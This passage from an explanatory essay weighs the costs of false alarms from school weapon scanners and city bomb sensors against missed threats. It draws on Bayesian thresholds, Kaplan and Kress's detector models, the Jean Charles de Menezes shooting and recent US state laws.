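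These costs are all invented, and the case for the bag check is fairly sensitive to them. If one entry in a million involved a gun, instead of one in 100,000, a check would be worth about 67 cents, which is less than it costs. The case against drawn guns is much less sensitive and would hold even if the ratio of costs were off by a factor of 100.

The result also changes with the evidence. If a reviewer can see someone pointing a rifle in a corridor, the threat is probably real and armed police might prevent several deaths, so sending them is clearly justified. Human review takes only a few seconds and can raise or lower p a lot before anyone decides whether to send police. At Kenwood High School, reviewers checked the alarm and cancelled it, but police came anyway.

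The same costs determine where to set a detector's threshold. By Bayes' rule, a reading justifies a response if its likelihood ratio is large enough:

likelihood ratio > (C_F / C_M) × (1 − base rate) / base rate

With one gun per 100,000 entries, the likelihood ratio has to exceed about 14 to justify a bag check and about 19,000 to justify police drawing their guns. The National Research Council's imaginary sensor has average readings of 10 for harmless cases and 15 for threats. Its threshold for a bag check would be 13.7, which detects 81% of threats and flags 0.7% of harmless people. For drawn guns it would be 16.9, which flags only about one harmless person in 540,000 but detects 10% of threats. Real readings rarely follow a bell curve that far out, so a school could not rely on the higher threshold. It would do better to use the lower threshold for bag checks and require other evidence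 before calling armed police.

At a threshold of 13.7, about 1 in 850 alarms is real, but only 1 in 7,000 is real among alarms with readings right at the threshold. Lowering the threshold would therefore add alarms that are not worth checking, even though the average alarm would still be worth checking.

### The costs in practice

Staff time is the easiest burden to measure. If each of the 4,200 alarms on a typical morning in Baltimore City's high schools takes 30 seconds to check, staff spend a total of 35 hours on them before lessons begin. Students also have to wait in line. At Midtown High School in Atlanta, the 1,700 students typically hold their laptops in the air as they walk through the scanners, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Georgia could become the first state to require weapon detection* (2026). This reduces the number of alarms but requires a little effort from every student.

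Equipment costs vary widely. Atlanta's school district estimated about $61,000 per elementary school for basic systems, a state representative said in WSB-TV's *Georgia could become first state to require weapons detectors in all schools*. Neighbouring Gwinnett County spent about $20 million on its middle and high schools. Suppose a $61,000 elementary school system lasts ten years and costs $18,000 a year to staff, for a total of $241,000. If each life saved is valued at $7 million, the systems would have to prevent about 34 deaths per decade for every 1,000 elementary schools to cover their cost. Counting injuries or assigning a higher value to a life would lower that number.

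Georgia legislators suggested that districts pay for detectors with existing state safety grants. But an assistant superintendent in Cobb County told Education Week that many districts have already committed that money to contracts with school police.

A false alarm can also close a school for part of the morning. According to MomLeft's newsletter article *Can AI Stop School Shootings?*, Brazoswood High School in Texas went into lockdown while parents were dropping off their children because ZeroEyes' software had flagged shadows from a ditch and a shrub as a possible gun, and a human reviewer had agreed. An hour's lockdown in a school of 1,000 students takes up 1,000 student hours, not counting any fear it causes.

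The fear that a false alarm causes is harder to measure in money. In their lawsuit, the four Kenwood students say they were afraid that one false move could get them killed, Simpson reports. They say an alarm about one boy led to searches of all four. The student wounded at Antioch High School is suing over a gun that the software missed, so the fear of lawsuits does not clearly push a school towards fewer alarms.

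False alarms also make later alarms less useful. *Insights for Critical Alarm-Based Warning Systems* (Dillon, Burns and John, 2018) gives two examples. In July 2012, three protesters set off an alarm when they got into the Y-12 nuclear facility in Tennessee, but security officers ignored it because the site had hundreds of false alarms a month. Officers inside the uranium store heard the protesters hammering on the wall and assumed it was maintenance work. On the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, the crew had left a gas alarm system partly disabled for a year so that false alarms would not wake people at night.

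X-ray body scanners also pose a health risk to people who never trigger an alarm. Mueller and Stewart use a standard but controversial method to put the cancer risk from one scan at about 1 in 60 million. They put an airline passenger's risk of dying in a terrorist attack at 1 in 90 million per flight. That second figure is the risk with airport security already in place, so the comparison is weaker evidence against the scanners than it seems.

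Money spent on detectors also can't be spent on other protection. Mueller and Stewart calculate that US spending against domestic terrorism, about $100 billion a year, would need to prevent about 7,000 deaths a year to be worthwhile. They double the value of a life from $7 million to $14 million to allow for the dread that terrorism causes. By their count, Islamist extremists had killed 19 people in the United States since the attacks of September 2001. The Los Angeles police, with a budget of $1.3 billion, would need to save about 185 lives a year at $7 million each, which Mueller and Stewart find plausible.

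A defender of the spending could reply that few people died because the spending worked. Mueller and Stewart think that is unlikely, but the number of deaths under existing security cannot show how many there would have been without it. Their figures also cover intelligence and policing, not just screening, so they are weak evidence about detectors in particular.

### The killing of Jean Charles de Menezes

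At worst, a false alarm ends in the death of a harmless person. On 22 July 2005, police in London shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, a 27-year-old Brazilian electrician, on an underground train at Stockwell station because they mistook him for a suicide bomber. No classifier was involved. Four bombers had killed 52 people in the city two weeks earlier, and four more had tried and failed to set off bombs the day before.

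Officers had found an address linked to one of the failed bombers and were watching the block of flats, where de Menezes also lived. When he left for work, the officer at the door did not get a picture of him to compare with the suspect. A surveillance team followed him onto a bus and then to the station without firmly identifying him. Firearms officers, who believed they were facing a bomber, ran onto the train and shot him in the head. In 2007 a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police of breaching health and safety law, but prosecutors charged no individual officer.

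The bombs of 7 July killed 13 people each on average. If we applied the decision rule and weighed only one innocent life against 13, the cutoff would be a 1 in 14 chance that the suspect had a bomb, so police could shoot someone who was 93% likely to be harmless. Most people would reject that, and the law requires much stronger grounds for killing someone. The calculation also compares shooting only with doing nothing, so it can justify an extreme response when a milder one would be enough. De Menezes travelled for about half an hour before he reached the train, and officers could have stopped and questioned him on the way.

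### Perfect bomb detectors in a city

Police who suspect a bomber have very little time, even if their evidence is perfect. In *Operational effectiveness of suicide-bomber-detector schemes*, Kaplan and Kress (2005) asked how many casualties cheap sensors would prevent if they detected every bomber within ten metres and never raised a false alarm. They reasoned that if perfect sensors did little good, real ones would do even less.

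They modelled a bomber on foot in two settings. In the first, a grid of streets, he arrives at a random intersection and walks past a row of shops until he finds one crowded enough to attack. Hidden sensors cover some of the intersections. The probability of detecting him in time is:

f / {f + (1 − f) × [1 − (1 − q)^k]}

Here f is the share of intersections with a sensor, q is the chance that a bomber chooses any given shop, and k is the number of shops along a block. With their values of q = 1/3 and k = 10, the part in square brackets is 0.98, so a bomber who gets past the first intersection nearly always attacks before he reaches another. Sensors at half the intersections therefore detect only about half the bombers.

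The second setting is a large plaza, where the bomber walks straight to the nearest gathering, 60 metres away on average. Even with sensors covering the whole plaza, the chance of detecting him at least ten seconds before the explosion is only 86%, because he sometimes arrives too close to the crowd. A plaza 500 metres square needs about 150 sensors for an 80% chance of a timely warning.

Without a warning, the bomb injures or kills an average of 28.5 people in a crowd of about 100. For comparison, Kaplan and Kress report that the average suicide bombing in Israel between 2001 and 2003 killed 5.5 people and injured 40.

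A warning saves people only if somebody acts on it. Police may try to stop the bomber, but if they succeed half the time, even perfect detection prevents only half the casualties. Bystanders may run or drop to the ground, but in the model either response can increase casualties, because people in a crowd shield those behind them and give less shelter when they spread out or lie down. The table shows the average number of casualties prevented per attack.

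| Response to the warning | Sensors | Street grid | Plaza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone drops to the ground | Full coverage | 19.7 | 16.9 |
| Everyone drops to the ground | Half coverage | 9.9 | 8.5 |
| Half the crowd gets away, very large bomb | Full coverage | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Half the crowd gets away, very large bomb | Half coverage | 3.7 | 3.2 |

Kaplan and Kress conclude that sensors across a city would not reliably reduce casualties from attacks at random places. In their best case, the sensors prevent 19.7 casualties, nearly 70% of the expected number, but this requires a sensor at every intersection and a crowd that understands the warning and reacts within seconds.

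It also requires sensors that are never wrong. Suppose a city put sensors at 100 intersections, each with 10,000 passers-by a day, and they wrongly flagged one person in 100,000, which is far below any false-alarm rate reported for people in this field. The city would have ten false alarms a day. If crowds were told to drop to the ground each time, people would soon stop doing it.

Kaplan and Kress were much more hopeful about detection at known targets with a checkpoint, such as airports, government buildings and major sports events. Everyone there has to pass a sensor, so a few machines give complete coverage, and guards are already standing beside them. Kaplan and Kress modelled only the streets and the plaza, so this was their judgement rather than a result.

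### Models with imperfect detectors

Later researchers dropped some of these assumptions. *Optimal placement of suicide bomber detectors* (2007) models an area with known targets and several entrances, where detectors are more likely to notice a bomber the longer he stays in range. The aim is to place the detectors where they minimise expected casualties.

Cotta and Gallardo (2019), in *New Perspectives on the Optimal Placement of Detectors for Suicide Bombers*, add the chance that the response fails. If D is the probability that every detector misses the attacker, θ the probability that police stop him after an alarm, and C the casualties he would otherwise cause, the expected casualties are:

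C × [D × θ + (1 − θ)]

If the detectors catch 80% of attackers and police stop half of those, expected casualties fall by only 40%. A city in that position would gain more from improving the police response than the detectors, because stopping every detected attacker would raise the reduction to 80%, while detecting every attacker would raise it only to 50%.

Cotta and Gallardo also challenge the assumption that attackers choose targets at random. In one version of their model the attacker prefers crowded targets, and in another he knows where the detectors are. Placing detectors well was harder with all four of the search methods they tried when the attacker had that knowledge.

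*Optimal Placement of Detectors to Minimize Casualties on a Manmade Attack* (2021) assumes that a second set of detectors backs up the first to avoid false alarms. This makes the model's treatment of errors more realistic, but confirmation would use up some of the few seconds that Kaplan and Kress allow for a response. All three studies minimise casualties from attacks, so their objective does not penalise stopping harmless people. They help defenders decide where to put sensors they have already decided to buy, but they do not overturn the 2005 argument about whether sensors across a city are worth buying.

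### The case for accepting many false alarms

A school entrance is a known target with a checkpoint, which is where Kaplan and Kress expected detectors to be useful. The case for a sensitive setting there starts from the fact that a false alarm delays a student by a minute, while a missed gun may lead to several deaths. A student at Apalachee High School in Georgia, where a shooting killed four people in 2024, said of the gunman's weapon, "That rifle would have never reached our hallways", the Los Angeles Times reported. Handlers of explosives-detection dogs face the same choice. *Explosive detection canines in the field* suggests that a team more willing to call an alert may be preferable despite extra false alarms, because a team too reluctant to call one may clear an area that contains a well-hidden explosive.

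Simple secondary checks can work at scale, as they do in airports. Dillon and colleagues built a risk model for the Transportation Security Administration in which officers settle an alarm with a pat-down or a bag search. Officers don't draw a gun on a passenger because a belt buckle set off an alarm. According to INFORMS's *To Prevent Terror Attacks, Strengthen Airport Screening of All Travelers*, Martonosi and Barnett found that better screening of every passenger might prevent more attacks than closer attention to suspects, even though it takes more time.

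Deterrence could further strengthen the case for bag checks. Suppose that for every gun guards find, the checks persuade nine other students to leave theirs at home. Each check would then prevent ten times as much harm, and the $1 bag check would be worthwhile even with only one gun per million entries. The checks could be very effective even at a school where guards never find a gun, because they might deter students from bringing one.

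The calculation supports this argument for bag checks as long as guards keep checking properly. If false alarms made them miss half the guns in flagged bags, a check in the original example would still be worth about $3.30, more than three times its cost. In practice, though, the margin is smaller. Even supporters of the systems told the Los Angeles Times that false alarms can dull searchers' attention and make them miss the few actual weapons. In April 2024 a Dallas student walked through metal detectors at his school's entrance and later shot a classmate in the thigh. School police blamed "human error", according to Education Week.

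The evidence on deterrence is much weaker. Atlanta's school police chief said the number of guns found in schools fell from 32 in the year before the district installed new scanners to four so far in the 2025–26 school year. But the second year was incomplete, and much else changed over the roughly five years the comparison covers. The new scanners also replaced older metal detectors, so the figures don't compare screening with no screening. The Los Angeles Times found little rigorous research showing that weapon detectors prevent school shootings.

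Research on attacks in public places is also at an early stage. *Situational Crime Prevention Measures to Prevent Terrorist Attacks Against Soft Targets* is a plan to map the evidence on protective measures in crowded places, including how strong it is and where it has gaps. Kaplan and Kress doubted that sensors would deter suicide bombers, who had repeatedly attacked openly defended targets. They also cited England's experience with visible street cameras, which neither deterred crime nor reassured the public. A student who carries a gun out of fear or to impress friends may be easier to deter than someone who expects to die.

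Dillon and colleagues warn that an adaptive adversary can switch from one way of attacking aviation to another, so deterring people from bringing guns to a checkpoint may not reduce attacks overall.

False alarms themselves produce none of these benefits. Deterrence depends on students believing that the scanner will find a gun, and a scanner that didn't alarm on laptops would deter them just as well. A higher false alarm rate is worth accepting only if it comes with a higher detection rate. A school can check this by carrying test weapons through the scanner at both settings. Even a tenfold benefit from deterrence would leave an unconfirmed scanner alarm far below the cutoff for responding with drawn guns.

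### What recent laws require

Recent state laws and bills deal more with installing detectors and reporting weapons than with false alarms. Georgia's House Bill 1023 would require weapons detection systems at the main entrances of every public school building by July 2027. Its sponsor told a House committee that school boards could choose anything from basic metal detectors to AI-based scanners. PRIA's bill-tracking page *Georgia HB 1023* lists the bill as passed, but this doesn't necessarily mean the governor signed it. Such a mandate leaves each district to decide how many false alarms it will accept.

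An Arizona law signed in 2026 lets a school board authorise its superintendent to modify a school's weapons detection system without the board's prior approval, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2370*. If "modify" includes the sensitivity setting, the superintendent alone could change both the detection rate and the number of students whom guards search. The superintendent could then quickly correct a setting that causes long queues, but parents may never hear that the scanner has become less likely to find a knife.

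In November 2025, Pennsylvania passed a law requiring schools to promptly tell parents, guardians and staff when someone possesses a weapon on school property or at a school event, according to National Law Review's *Schools in Pennsylvania Must Notify Parents About Weapons Incidents* (2025). A count of these notices would include guns and knives that a scanner missed and staff found later, which alarm logs leave out. It would not include false alarms, because the duty applies only when there is an actual weapon.

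A 2025 Tennessee bill would have funded a pilot programme for AI weapons detection in schools. Its text on the legislative tracker LegiPlex requires each system to be capable of "immediately notifying law enforcement and school administration" when it detects a weapon. Immediate notification saves time in a real attack, but if police are notified before a reviewer has looked at the image, they may respond to an alarm that is almost certainly false. A safer version would send the image to reviewers first and give them, say, 20 seconds to decide.

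Standard 092, which covers explosives-detection dogs, offers a model for a performance standard for school scanners. It recommends that training and certification include searches like those the dogs will face at work. In *Explosive detection canines in the field*, dog teams that did well on the standard's controlled test also tended to do well in realistic scenarios, so the certificate gives a buyer some idea of performance in use. An equivalent for school scanners would test them at the sensitivity setting the school uses and publish both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.
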